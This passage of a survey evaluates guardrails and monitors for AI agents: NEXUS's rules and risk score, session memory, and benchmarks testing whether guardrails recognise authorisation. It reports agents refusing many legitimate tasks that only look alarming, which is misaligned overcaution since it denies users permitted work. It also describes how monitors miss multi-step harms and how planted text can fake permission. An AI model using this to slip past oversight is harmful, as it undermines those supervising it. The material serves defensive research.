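In some hybrids, the rules and the judge may also become less independent over time. Yang's June version turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules to reduce calls to the model. In a simulation, the share of actions that went to the judge fell from 50% to 44%. But a rule learned from a judge can repeat the judge's mistakes, and the rules will then be less likely to catch what the judge misses.

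## NEXUS: a hybrid monitor on familiar and unfamiliar plans

Yang's rules for AgentTrust were far less accurate on unfamiliar actions, and adding a judge that could only make verdicts stricter did not fully restore the accuracy. NEXUS, a hybrid guardrail from July 2026, is a simpler case of the same problem. It uses a small statistical model instead of an LLM judge, so it checks a plan in about 0.2 milliseconds and a person can follow its verdicts by hand. Its developers tested it on their own plans, on R-Judge and AgentHarm, and on a set of plans that avoids the vocabulary of its rules.

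### How NEXUS reaches a verdict

NEXUS checks a whole plan before any of it runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its arguments, its category (such as file, database or network), its side effects and its cost. Labels also mark whether the step is irreversible and whether it touches sensitive data.

Nine fixed rules check these labels for problems such as missing permissions, exceeded budgets and irreversible actions. An argument inspector then checks the values inside each call for passwords, personal data, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses. Every violation has a severity of medium, high or critical.

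The learned part is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. It uses nine features of the plan. For the clean-up on the log server, they might be:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 3 |
| Any irreversible step | 1 (yes) |
| File steps | 2 |
| Database steps | 0 |
| Network steps | 1 |
| Any sensitive step | 0 (no) |
| Total estimated cost | 3 |
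| Number of different tool categories | 2 |
| Any step that deletes | 1 (yes) |

NEXUS first converts each feature to a standard scale, z = (value − training average) / training standard deviation. The risk score is then

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + c)).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Platt scaling, a second fitting step on 60 separate plans, sets a and c to bring the scores closer to the actual share of unsafe plans. None of the nine features depends on the user's request, the order of the steps or the arguments, so a plan to delete the backups would get the same score as a plan to delete the old logs if the labels matched.

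Let n be the number of critical violations. NEXUS goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

- **Block** if n ≥ 2, or if n = 1 and ρ ≥ 0.75.
- **Ask for confirmation** if n = 1 and ρ < 0.75.
- **Ask for confirmation** if there is a high-severity violation.
- **Ask for revision** if there is a medium-severity violation.
- **Ask for confirmation** if ρ ≥ 0.70.
- **Allow** otherwise.

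Suppose a rule flags the irreversible deletion of the logs as a critical violation and nothing else fires, so n = 1. If a × s + c is 1.5, then ρ = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82, and NEXUS blocks the plan. If it is 0.5, then ρ = 0.62, and NEXUS asks the user to confirm. If the argument inspector also flags the log folder as a critical violation, then n = 2 and NEXUS blocks the plan whatever the score. If the firm lets its engineers clear old logs, all three verdicts are wrong blocks, and NEXUS could not have allowed the plan at any score.

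Because of the order of the list, adding a violation to a plan can make the response milder. A plan with no violations and a score of 0.9 leads to a request for confirmation, but the same plan with a medium-severity violation leads to a request for revision, which the developers rate as less disruptive.

Platt scaling worked well on the developers' test plans, reducing the average gap between the predicted and actual share of unsafe plans from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The developers measured this gap across 15 score bands, which held fewer than nine plans each on average, so the exact figure means little.

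A larger problem is that about four-fifths of the plans in the dataset are unsafe. A plan with a score of 0.75 is therefore slightly less likely to be harmful than the average plan. In a workplace where 2% of plans were harmful, the same plan would have about a 1.5% chance of being harmful. The developers would need to recalibrate the score before anyone there could read it as a probability.

### What the learned score added

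The developers' dataset has 428 plans, of which 420 come from templates they wrote. They tested NEXUS on 128 of them. It stopped 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and allowed 24 of the 25 safe ones. With so few safe plans, the true false-positive rate for plans like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The developers also switched off parts of NEXUS to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Unsafe plans stopped | Safe plans stopped | Exactly the right verdict |
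|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 94.2% | 4.0% | 36.7% |
| Score only | 37.9% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Argument inspector only | 25.2% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Rules and inspector | 94.2% | 4.0% | 36.7% |
| Rules and score | 94.2% | 4.0% | 64.1% |
| All three | 94.2% | 4.0% | 64.1% |

Adding the score to the rules in NEXUS moved 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", and all 35 deserved a block. This is useful because a tired user may approve a dangerous plan when asked to confirm it. But NEXUS stopped the same plans with or without the score, so the hybrid did not provide the benefit people usually expect, which is catching what the rules miss.

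Even with the score, NEXUS gave the wrong verdict on 46 of the 128 plans. Seven of these errors are the missed harms and the wrong block, so the other 39 must be unsafe plans that it stopped in the wrong way. The developers report that NEXUS correctly handled every plan that needed confirmation or revision. If so, all 39 should have been blocked but received a milder verdict.

Some of the reported numbers conflict. The developers report an F1 of 0.949 for NEXUS, but the counts above give 0.965. They also report that rules alone scored an F1 of 0.273 on the 19 plans involving sensitive data and 0 on the nine plans in which harm builds up over several steps. Those scores imply that the rules missed 25 unsafe plans, but the table above shows six misses.

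The most likely explanation is that the "rules only" test left the argument inspector switched on. Adding the inspector to the score alone raised catches from 39 to 58, a gain of 19. If the rules alone caught 78 plans, the same gain would bring them to exactly 97. So the inspector probably catches passwords and private data that the rules miss, but the ablation can't measure how much it adds.

The poor result for the score alone is also doubtful. In a separate comparison, the developers report that a reproduction of the same logistic regression caught 94.2% of unsafe plans with a precision of 99.0%, as good as the full hybrid. The calibration results also conflict with the poor result. If 64 unsafe plans had scored below 0.70, as the table implies, the mean squared error of the probabilities would be at least 0.045, but the developers report 0.041. Of three other learned models that also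 used counts of the inspector's findings as input, two caught 94.2% of the unsafe plans and stopped no safe ones. So the results don't show that rules are necessary for catching unsafe plans, at least when the plans come from templates.

The developers list 300 plans for training, 128 for testing and 63 for choosing thresholds. That makes 491, but the dataset has only 428 plans, so the 63 must overlap with the training or test plans. The developers also give conflicting accounts of the thresholds. In one place they say they chose 0.75 and 0.70 using those 63 plans. Elsewhere they report that 0.30 and 0.10 did best on the 63 plans, and that they kept 0.75 and 0.70, which did better on the test plans.

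This makes the 64.1% slightly optimistic, but the main result still holds. NEXUS gave the right verdict on between 59.4% and 66.7% of plans across the four reported pairs of thresholds, far above the 36.7% for rules alone.

### The individual errors

NEXUS wrongly blocked only one plan on its own test. The plan was to read a file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed. The permission rule flagged the plan even though computing a hash alters nothing, so the permissions listed for the steps probably triggered it, rather than what the steps would do.

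Another wrong block came from a separate test of indirect prompt injection, with 100 attacks and 100 harmless counterparts. The argument inspector flagged a harmless plan to clean up temporary files because the path began with "/tmp/", the usual name of a temporary folder. The inspector matches any text that resembles a sensitive path, even when the files there are meant to be thrown away. This was the hybrid's only error on the test, and rules alone made none. The developers suggest labelling folders as temporary, private or secret, and treating reading differently from deletion.

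NEXUS stopped all 100 attacks. It also stopped every attack in a second version of the test, which used five styles of planted instruction, including polite requests and false claims of authority. The developers varied the wording but kept the resulting unsafe call the same. NEXUS does not process the planted text, so the wording could not affect its output. The test doesn't show how NEXUS would handle an attack that leads to an unfamiliar call, or to one that looks ordinary.

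The developers describe the six missed harms as plans with weak or absent rule signals. The results by category show that all six involved harm that builds up over several steps. NEXUS's F1 of 0.5 on the nine plans in that category means that it caught three and missed six, while it caught every unsafe plan in the other categories.

The developers report that even lowering the threshold for confirmation to 0.10 left the catch rate at 94.2%, so the score gave each of the six missed plans less than a 10% chance of being unsafe. The rules and the score rely on the same labels, so a plan whose labels look harmless gets past both.

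### From synthetic plans to other test sets

The next table compares NEXUS's results on four test sets with the F1 of a guardrail that stops everything. The stopping rates for R-Judge and AgentHarm follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Test set | Harmful share of cases | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Reported F1 | F1 if everything were stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
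| NEXUS's own test | 80% | 94% | 4% | 0.949 | 0.892 |
| R-Judge | 53% | 86% | 16% | 0.861 | 0.690 |
| AgentHarm | 50% | 70% | 68% | 0.591 | 0.667 |
| Stress test | 83% | 79–94% (figures conflict) | 46% | 0.881 | 0.904 |

The share of harmless cases that NEXUS stopped rose by more than the share of harmful cases it stopped fell. The F1 scores don't show this clearly, especially on the stress test, where the seemingly good score of 0.881 is lower than the score for stopping every plan.

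**R-Judge.** The developers converted R-Judge's records into plans and used keyword tables to guess each tool's category and effects. NEXUS scored an F1 of 0.861, against 0.849 for rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The test statistic is consistent with seven extra catches and one extra error by NEXUS among 564 records.

NEXUS's whole advantage over rules alone came from a check added to the argument inspector, not from the learned score. The developers added the check after looking at R-Judge records that NEXUS got wrong. In one, a user wanted to let a guest in through a smart lock between 2 and 3 pm, and the agent granted permanent access. The check asks for confirmation whenever a call grants permanent or recurring access, and it raised F1 from 0.848 to 0.861. It is a sensible check, but R-Judge is no longer an independent test of it.

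NEXUS's rules alone caught 84.1% of the unsafe records and flagged about 16% of the safe ones. The five rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught less than a quarter of the unsafe records at a similar false-positive rate. This gap is far larger than any improvement from the rest of NEXUS, although the two studies also prepared the records differently.

R-Judge's make-up may favour NEXUS's approach. Yuan and colleagues took 414 of its 569 records from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, its record usually contains an extra action, such as a transfer or a new permission, that a rule can recognise. NEXUS's F1 was about 0.9 or higher on finance, programming and web records but only 0.518 on smart-home devices. One of its remaining smart-home errors involved an agent that searched for "Jason" and emailed the wrong person. Catching this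 mistake would require comparing the email with the earlier search results.

NEXUS's F1 was also lower, at 0.832, on the 491 records the developers could convert into real plans. It must therefore have done better on the remaining, dialogue-only records, which the developers represented with placeholder steps. A placeholder contains little for a rule to inspect, so part of the 0.861 probably reflects the conversion rather than NEXUS's ability to recognise harm. On the full sessions, the smallest *AgentDoG* classifier caught nearly all the unsafe records at about the same false-positive rate.

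The largest improvement came from retraining. The developers trained the score on four-fifths of the R-Judge records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every record. F1 rose to 0.892, from 0.848 for the version trained on synthetic plans. They take this as a sign that the nine features carry over to other data, which is fair, but the learned weights did not. A company would need labelled sessions of its own to get the benefit.

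On AgentHarm's 176 malicious tasks and 176 harmless counterparts, NEXUS had a precision of 0.508 and a recall of 0.705, which means it flagged 124 of the malicious tasks and 120 of the harmless ones. Flagging 70% of the tasks at random would have done about as well. Rules alone scored the same F1 as NEXUS.

The developers built each plan from the names of the tools that the task requires and left out the user's request. In the passport example, Andriushchenko and colleagues' malicious task needs a dark-web search, a web-page reader and an email tool. The tool names don't reveal that the email orders a forged passport, and the argument inspector had no email to read. NEXUS therefore had almost no basis for separating the two groups. This reflects the limited information it received more than a limit of hybrids in general. The developers suggest a guardrail such as TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe*,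 as a better comparison because it considers the interaction history.

The description of this test is inconsistent too. The developers mention eight categories of harm, but AgentHarm has 11. An appendix gives 66 harmful and 44 harmless tasks, but the reported recall corresponds to a whole number of tasks only if there were 176 harmful ones, so the main description is probably right. The conclusion that NEXUS could not tell the two groups apart does not depend on the number of categories.

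For a stress test, the developers wrote 200 plans without using the vocabulary of NEXUS's rules. They labelled 35 "allow", 71 "block", 54 "confirm" and 40 "revise". NEXUS wrongly stopped 16 of the 35 plans labelled "allow", blocking three and asking for confirmation of 13. It stopped 13 of the 20 safe plans that the developers had designed to look suspicious, but only two of the 12 that summarised data or reduced the amount in use.

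If these rates held in a workplace where 2% of plans were harmful, fewer than one in 20 of NEXUS's interventions would be on a harmful plan. With the rates from NEXUS's own test plans, it would be about one in three. A real workplace would probably have a smaller share of suspicious-looking plans than the stress test, so NEXUS's false-positive rate there might be well below 46%. But a system administrator's agent might propose suspicious-looking plans all day.

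NEXUS never chose "revise". Under its policy, only a medium-severity violation leads to a revision, and a high score can lead only to a block or a request for confirmation. It therefore cannot recommend a narrower version of a plan that matches no medium-severity rule. Of the 40 plans that needed revision, it allowed 15 and sent 25 to the user for confirmation. The user would then have to notice the problem and work out the change alone.

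The reported figures give three different rates for unsafe plans that got through. The table of verdicts gives 23 of 165, or 14%. A summary table gives 21%, but the recall of 0.939 in the same table implies 6%. The 6% is probably a mistake, because 0.939 lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.728 to 0.849. Results for individual types of plan add up to at least 27 missed plans, more than the 23 in the table of verdicts, so 21% is the most plausible rate.

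The finding about safe plans is better supported. The table of verdicts, the summary and the results by type all give 16 wrong blocks out of 35 safe plans. None of the results includes a "revise" verdict. The stress test can't support a precise miss rate, or the developers' claim that NEXUS reached 92% of GPT-4o's performance. That figure compares NEXUS's F1 of 0.881 with 0.956 for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that they used as an LLM judge. By the same measure, a monitor that stopped every plan would have reached 95%.

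GPT-4o also often chose the wrong one of the four verdicts. It was right on 55.5% of the plans, compared with 43.5% for NEXUS (48.5% according to the table of verdicts), and took about 1.2 seconds per plan.

### Session memory

The six harms that NEXUS missed on its own test all built up over several steps. In one of the developers' examples, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and sends the contents to an outside web address. The last call looks like an ordinary network request if the guardrail no longer has a record of the file.

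Without training NEXUS further, the developers made it track the sensitive items the agent has accessed, the permissions the agent has gathered, the number of times it has attempted something unsafe, and its total spending. They also added rules, such as one that stops a call that sends data out if the call includes a sensitive item from earlier in the session.

They tested the memory on 120 scripted sessions. In 95 of them, one turn made the session unsafe:

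| Type of session | Number | Caught without memory | Caught with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensitive data, then sending it out | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Gathering more and more permissions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accessing sensitive data bit by bit | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Repeated unsafe attempts | 20 | 0 | 20 |

NEXUS also allowed all 25 harmless sessions, with and without memory.

This is good evidence that the rules had failed for lack of information about earlier steps, but much weaker evidence of how often memory would work in practice. The developers wrote both the sessions and the memory, and the items in memory closely match the patterns in the sessions. The figure of zero without memory is also uncertain, because the notes released with the dataset give an F1 of about 0.5 for a version that checks each turn separately. The monitor made no errors on the 25 harmless sessions, but that result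 is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 13%.

Because NEXUS remembers earlier attempts, one wrong block can also lead to more mistakes. In one session, NEXUS blocks three deletions and, because of those attempts, asks for confirmation when the agent then tries to read a sensitive file. If the deletions had been harmless, the wrong blocks would have led to an unwarranted confirmation request. Agents often retry blocked calls, as they did with LeanGuard, so a single overly broad rule could make NEXUS treat a session as suspicious within a few steps.

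A related problem has appeared in chat guardrails. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested a weighted sum of three signals: how far a conversation has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the chatbot has become less likely to refuse. They paired harmful conversations with harmless ones of the same length and on similar topics. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the weighted sum also flagged 66.7% of the harmless ones.

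The sum was misleading partly because it counted names. Harmless conversations about people such as Marie Curie contained more recognisable names than harmful ones about invented people, so the harmless ones looked riskier. NEXUS could have the same problem with a support agent that opens a customer's record and then emails the customer, because an agent leaking data would also read private data and then send a message.

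Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network on the three signals, and it flagged only 0.8% of the harmless conversations. But the training and test conversations came from the same generator. Mishra and colleagues also point out that a scripted test can easily give away the answer. In an older collection of conversations, every harmful one has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

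For agents with tools, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a classifier with a memory of its own. DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the session and updates it at every step, so a long session costs no more per call than a short one. Before each call runs, it predicts the summary that would follow and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the call itself is harmful. The other estimates whether the session is heading for harm, and its training target for a step d steps before the first harmful one is

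y = e^−((d − 1) / r),

where r controls how quickly the target falls with distance. DreamGuard combines the two scores with recent values of the second, so that several weak signs can add up to a warning.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of sessions in which risk builds up gradually. They set its thresholds on safe sessions from the same collection and then used them unchanged on three other test sets:

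| Test set | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmless sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (new sessions) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The first row appears to include only 27 harmless sessions, so its 3.7% false-positive rate would be a single false alarm. On the other sets, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the harmful sessions and its false-positive rate was about three to eight times as high, so memory doesn't protect a guardrail from distribution shift.

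The running summary did help reduce false alarms. On ASSE-Security, a version of DreamGuard without it stopped every harmful session but also 73.7% of the harmless ones. The summary of earlier events allowed DreamGuard to let many suspicious-looking calls through.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's successful interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the first harmful call. Lin and colleagues count these early stops as successes because the session later turned harmful, but the stopped call was not harmful in itself. A user with a good reason for making that call would see the same stop as a mistake.

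## Can a guardrail tell an authorised action from a harmful one?

Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting twelve branches from a company's shared code repository. A branch is a separate line of work and may hold changes that exist nowhere else. In one session, the user listed those twelve branches and asked the agent to delete them. In another, the user only asked it to "clean up old branches", and the agent picked twelve shared branches whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic lists a deletion based on that vague request among the actions its guardrail should block, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

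If the same command is authorised in one session and harmful in another, a guardrail that receives only the command has to treat both cases alike. Neither better rules nor a better classifier can fix this. Sceptics of the debate over rules versus classifiers think many guardrail errors have this cause.

### The lowest possible error

Let p be the probability that a guardrail flags a particular input. For a rule, p is either 0 or 1. If a harmless case and a harmful case produce the same input, the guardrail flags both with probability p, so on such pairs

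false-positive rate + false-negative rate = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Whether the guardrail blocks every branch deletion, allows every one or decides at random, its two error rates (the share of authorised deletions it blocks and the share of harmful ones it allows) sum to 1. On AgentHarm, *NEXUS* received the names of the tools without the user's request, and its error rates summed to 0.98.

Usually the inputs differ a little. Let H(x) be the share of harmful cases that produce the input x, B(x) the share of harmless cases that do, and g(x) the probability that the guardrail flags x. Then

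false-positive rate + false-negative rate = Σ g(x)B(x) + Σ (1 − g(x))H(x) = 1 − Σ g(x)(H(x) − B(x)).

This is smallest when the guardrail flags every input that is more common among harmful cases and allows the rest. The amount subtracted from 1 is then the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − B(x)|,

and the smallest possible sum of the error rates is 1 − TV. The distance is 0 when harmful and harmless cases produce the same inputs equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same input. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives this result for any test that has to choose between two distributions. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, writes the same minimum as the overlap of the distributions, Σ min(H(x), B(x)).

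Suppose a guardrail for branch deletions also receives the user's message, with these invented shares:

| What the user said | Harmless deletions | Harmful deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Named these branches | 60% | 10% |
| "Clean up old branches" | 30% | 40% |
| Nothing about branches | 10% | 50% |

The distance is ½ × (50% + 10% + 40%) = 50%, so the two error rates can't sum to less than 50%. The guardrail with the lowest sum blocks every deletion unless the user named the branches. It blocks 40% of the harmless deletions and misses 10% of the harmful ones.

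Suppose the guardrail can also check who created the branches. Vague requests involving the user's own branches account for 28% of all harmless deletions and 5% of all harmful ones. Vague requests involving other people's branches account for 2% and 35%. The distance rises to 73%. A guardrail that also allows vague requests when the branches are the user's own would wrongly block 12% of harmless deletions and miss 15% of harmful ones, a sum of 27%.

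The sum weights both errors equally, while Ray's curve also covers the other trade-offs. Extra information never makes either limit worse, but it improves them only if it helps separate harmful from harmless cases. These results apply to the best possible guardrail, but a real model can do worse when it receives more text.

The formula also doesn't show how common such cases are. Only 62 of StepGuard's 575 errors were in categories that mention authorisation, but many of its 134 wrong blocks on sensitive tools may have had the same cause.

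### The same operation with and without permission

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether guardrails respond to evidence of permission. Their October 2026 test set has 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as a refund, a software deployment or a change to a patient's care plan, in four contexts. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it. The operation, its arguments and the policy stay the same, and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, an employee's authority to approve refunds might be active in one context and revoked in another.

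The two contexts that permit an action often do so for different reasons, such as a direct grant and a handoff from a colleague, so a guardrail may accept one valid permission and reject the other. Three security specialists independently labelled all 200 contexts, agreed on 186, and settled the rest by discussion. Jing and colleagues used ten scenarios to check their software and the other 40, which contain 160 contexts, for the test.

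A guardrail that ignored the evidence would have error rates that sum to 100%, as with the branch command. The table compares the summed error rates of eight guardrails with that figure. An output that the software could not read counts as a stop.

| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations stopped (of 80) | Sum of error rates | Scenarios with all four contexts right (of 40) |
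|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 26% | 25 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 14 | 8 | 28% | 24 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 35% | 20 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 78% | 2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 90% | 3 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 101% | 0 |

Two guardrails made no mistakes: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model prompted as a judge, and Safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that applies a written policy. So a model can judge authorisation when it is given the evidence. The other guardrails had the same evidence, so their errors come from misinterpreting it.

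The guardrails erred in different directions. Nemotron and Qwen3Guard allowed most forbidden operations. Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard for contrast; it checks for harmful content, which an unauthorised refund doesn't contain. Qwen3.5-9B wrongly blocked more operations than it wrongly allowed, while NeMo Guardrails and Granite Guardian wrongly allowed more than they wrongly blocked. PolicyGuard returned no readable verdict in 67 of the 160 cases.

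Scoring whole scenarios is also much stricter than scoring single cases. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 87% of the contexts, but it got all four contexts right in only 25 of the 40 scenarios (62.5%).

Jing and colleagues also ran tests with 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that work out permissions from a formal policy. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. Safeguard allowed 12 of the 448 forbidden requests but stopped 179 of the 767 permitted ones. Qwen3.5-9B allowed 261 forbidden requests and stopped 111 permitted ones. In 24 pairs of cases, the policy and the request were the same, but the recorded facts made one case permitted and the other forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B got both cases right in 23 pairs, Safeguard in 20 and Qwen3.5-9B in 4.

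Safeguard wrongly denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted. The policy makes submitters editors and editors viewers, so she had permission indirectly. Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

The rule-based programs OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers for this test. A company that keeps its permissions in such a program can have its guardrail query the program instead of asking a model to interpret the policy. The guardrail would then need the model only for evidence in ordinary language, such as an email that delegates authority.

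Adding a second reviewer would have done little to improve authorisation decisions. If Safeguard had reviewed every request that Qwen3.5-27B approved, it would have blocked the one wrongly approved request and another 171 permitted requests. Using Qwen3.5-9B as the second reviewer instead would have caught no errors and blocked 109 permitted requests.

A guardrail can also appear to respect authorisation because its output is faulty. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its verdict. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but 58 of them were stopped only because the software couldn't read the model's reply. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations ran. When the software forced the model to write in a valid format, 71 of the permitted operations ran and the forbidden ones were still all stopped.

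When the model gave a bare verdict, 60 permitted operations ran. With the longer format, 13 more ran, but 2 of the original 60 did not. One of the two was a $75 refund by an employee with authority to approve up to $100. A company that checked only the totals would not have noticed that this permission no longer worked.

These tests are easier for guardrails than most real sessions. Each case supplies the relevant policy and evidence in a short text and asks for a single decision. In a long session, the evidence may be scattered over hours of messages, or missing because nobody wrote it down.

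### Suspicious wording and routine wording

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also varies permission within groups of related tasks, but it changes the wording as well. Each of its 1,000 groups starts with a harmful task. A language model disguises the task as routine work, writes a harmless version, and then rewrites the harmless version in alarming language. All four tasks use the same tools and a similar sequence of steps.

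One group of tasks involves a $50,000 invoice. In the authorised task, which sounds alarming, the agent is asked to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a log kept in an isolated test environment. In the harmful task, which sounds routine, the agent is asked to prepare for an audit by entering an "adjusted amount" and uploading the log to the company's financial system.

Yang and colleagues mainly tested agents, in 17 configurations. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the disguised harmful tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked alarming. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks but acted safely on only 66.4% of the harmful ones. In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common failure within a group was handling the harmful task safely but failing the authorised one.

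Yang and colleagues also tried GuardAgent, which writes a short program for each check, on four of the agents. They compared it with their own "aligner", a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses an action. In each cell, the first figure is the share of authorised tasks that look alarming but were completed, and the second is the share of disguised harmful tasks that were handled safely.

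| Agent's model | No addition | GuardAgent | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 18.2% / 99.9% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 36.4% / 98.9% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 26.0% / 94.6% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 26.8% / 91.9% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

GuardAgent improved safety for all four models but reduced the completion of authorised tasks by more than ten percentage points for two of them. It can only stop actions, so it can't help when an agent refuses an authorised task. The aligner raised completion for all four models without reducing safety on the disguised tasks for any of them. Because it had no access to hidden facts, its gains suggest that the agents could have done much better with the information available to them.

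The aligner's training tasks came from the same generator as the test tasks, so it may have learned patterns specific to that generator, for example that a mention of a test environment usually marks an authorised task. The aligner also lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety score across the four kinds of task from 99.4% to 95.5%. The score on the disguised tasks did not change, so the losses came from the other three kinds.

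AgentBoundary is a weaker test of authorisation than the one by Jing and colleagues because the requests themselves differ. The harmful invoice task doesn't mention what the supplier actually charged, so an honest bookkeeper could have written something similar. Human annotators judged the disguised and alarming tasks clearly distinct in 98% of checks, but some labels may still depend on how suspicious the reader is.

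### Adding the instruction and the screen

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A guardrail cannot judge a click from its position alone, so these guardrails receive a screenshot, a text description of the screen, the user's instruction and the proposed action. They label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

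People labelled 324 actions using the same information the guardrails had, so missing information should not explain the guardrails' errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of four guardrails, was right on 79.9% of the actions. It made no mistakes on 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but all 49 were harmless, so they tested only whether it would block harmless actions.

Another 58 actions came from tasks to which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had added a hazard. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser's history, which also contains two other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. The agent should leave those two alone. Gemini judged half of the 58 correctly, while a guardrail that allowed all of them would have been right on 53%.

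Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent through 45 tasks with added hazards. Without a guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as the guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and Gemini halted the other 2. Gemini corrected one unsafe run and halted another, but it also halted a run that was safe without it. The instruction and the guardrail therefore did not prevent most of the harm.

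Even a guardrail that read the screen perfectly couldn't always tell whether the user had authorised an action. In one task, the user asks the agent to save a presentation on the desktop as "pre.pptx", and a file with that name is already there. OSGuard counts overwriting it as unsafe. This is a sensible default, but a user who wanted to replace the old version could have given the same instruction, and the screen would look the same.

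OSGuard doesn't include a test without the screen or the instruction, so it can't show how much each one helps. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using 24 scenarios in which a change of circumstances makes a normally safe action harmful. For example, leaving a running process alone is usually safe, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files. Three guardrails that received only the action caught none of the 24 harmful actions. A judge that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and blocked no safe actions.

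Choi and Kwon treat the judge's result as an upper bound because a deployed guardrail would first have to find out what had changed. With only 24 cases, the judge's true catch rate could be as low as about 86%.

### What more context costs

Defenders of guardrails can accept this limit and argue for giving guardrails more context, such as the policy, ownership records and the session's history. Results from Jing and colleagues and from Choi and Kwon support this view, as do the calls stopped by LeanGuard, which can look up the shop's records. Sankar and colleagues report that 268 of the stopped calls acted on something the customer did not own, which the call alone would not have revealed.

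However, someone has to supply the facts that fixed checks need. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes such checks for agents in three test settings. The tools required extra parameters to carry these facts in 6 of 16 cases in τ²-bench and 6 of 8 in a medical test set. The original medical tasks also lacked the patient information needed for authorisation, so the researchers had to give it to the simulated users. Because the agent fills in the extra parameters, a guardrail that trusts them could accept a false claim from a mistaken or hijacked agent.

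The facts also have to be current. A guardrail's copy of the permissions can be out of date by the time the call runs, as with the expired approval that Zheng and colleagues tested.

Adding text to a model's input can also change its verdict, even if the text is harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested chat guardrails on queries with related documents attached, as many chatbots do when they look up information. With five documents, about 14% of the verdicts changed. Among the changed verdicts, 72% of those on unsafe queries went from right to wrong, compared with 33% of those on safe queries. If about 14% of verdicts changed in both groups, misses rose by roughly six percentage points and wrong blocks fell by roughly five.

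The researchers suggest that the guardrails associated ordinary informative text with safety. An agent's session contains a lot of such text, including file listings, documentation and routine emails. The guardrails tested were built for chat, so the effect may differ in size for agent guardrails.

Planted text is a greater danger, because text that could prove permission can also fake it, as with Ray's false claim of an administrator's approval. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier partly for this reason. It also found that the classifier was worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request when it saw tool results and the agent's own messages. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

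Marking information as unverified can make a model ignore it even when it is true. Choi and Kwon tested this with seven models that had to choose an action themselves in 351 dilemmas, rather than checking someone else's. When a factual update made the usual action harmful, models that had first chosen that action kept to it in 25.0% of cases on average. The average rose to 44.4% when the prompt described the same update as unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Describing the update as verified lowered the average only to 22.5%.

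A safer approach is to accept evidence of permission only from sources that an attacker can't easily write to, such as an access-control system or the user's own messages. LeanGuard and NOMOS largely work this way. The approach excludes some genuine permissions, such as a manager's approval in an email that the agent has read. It also fails when no record exists, for example when nobody has written down whether engineers may delete each other's branches.

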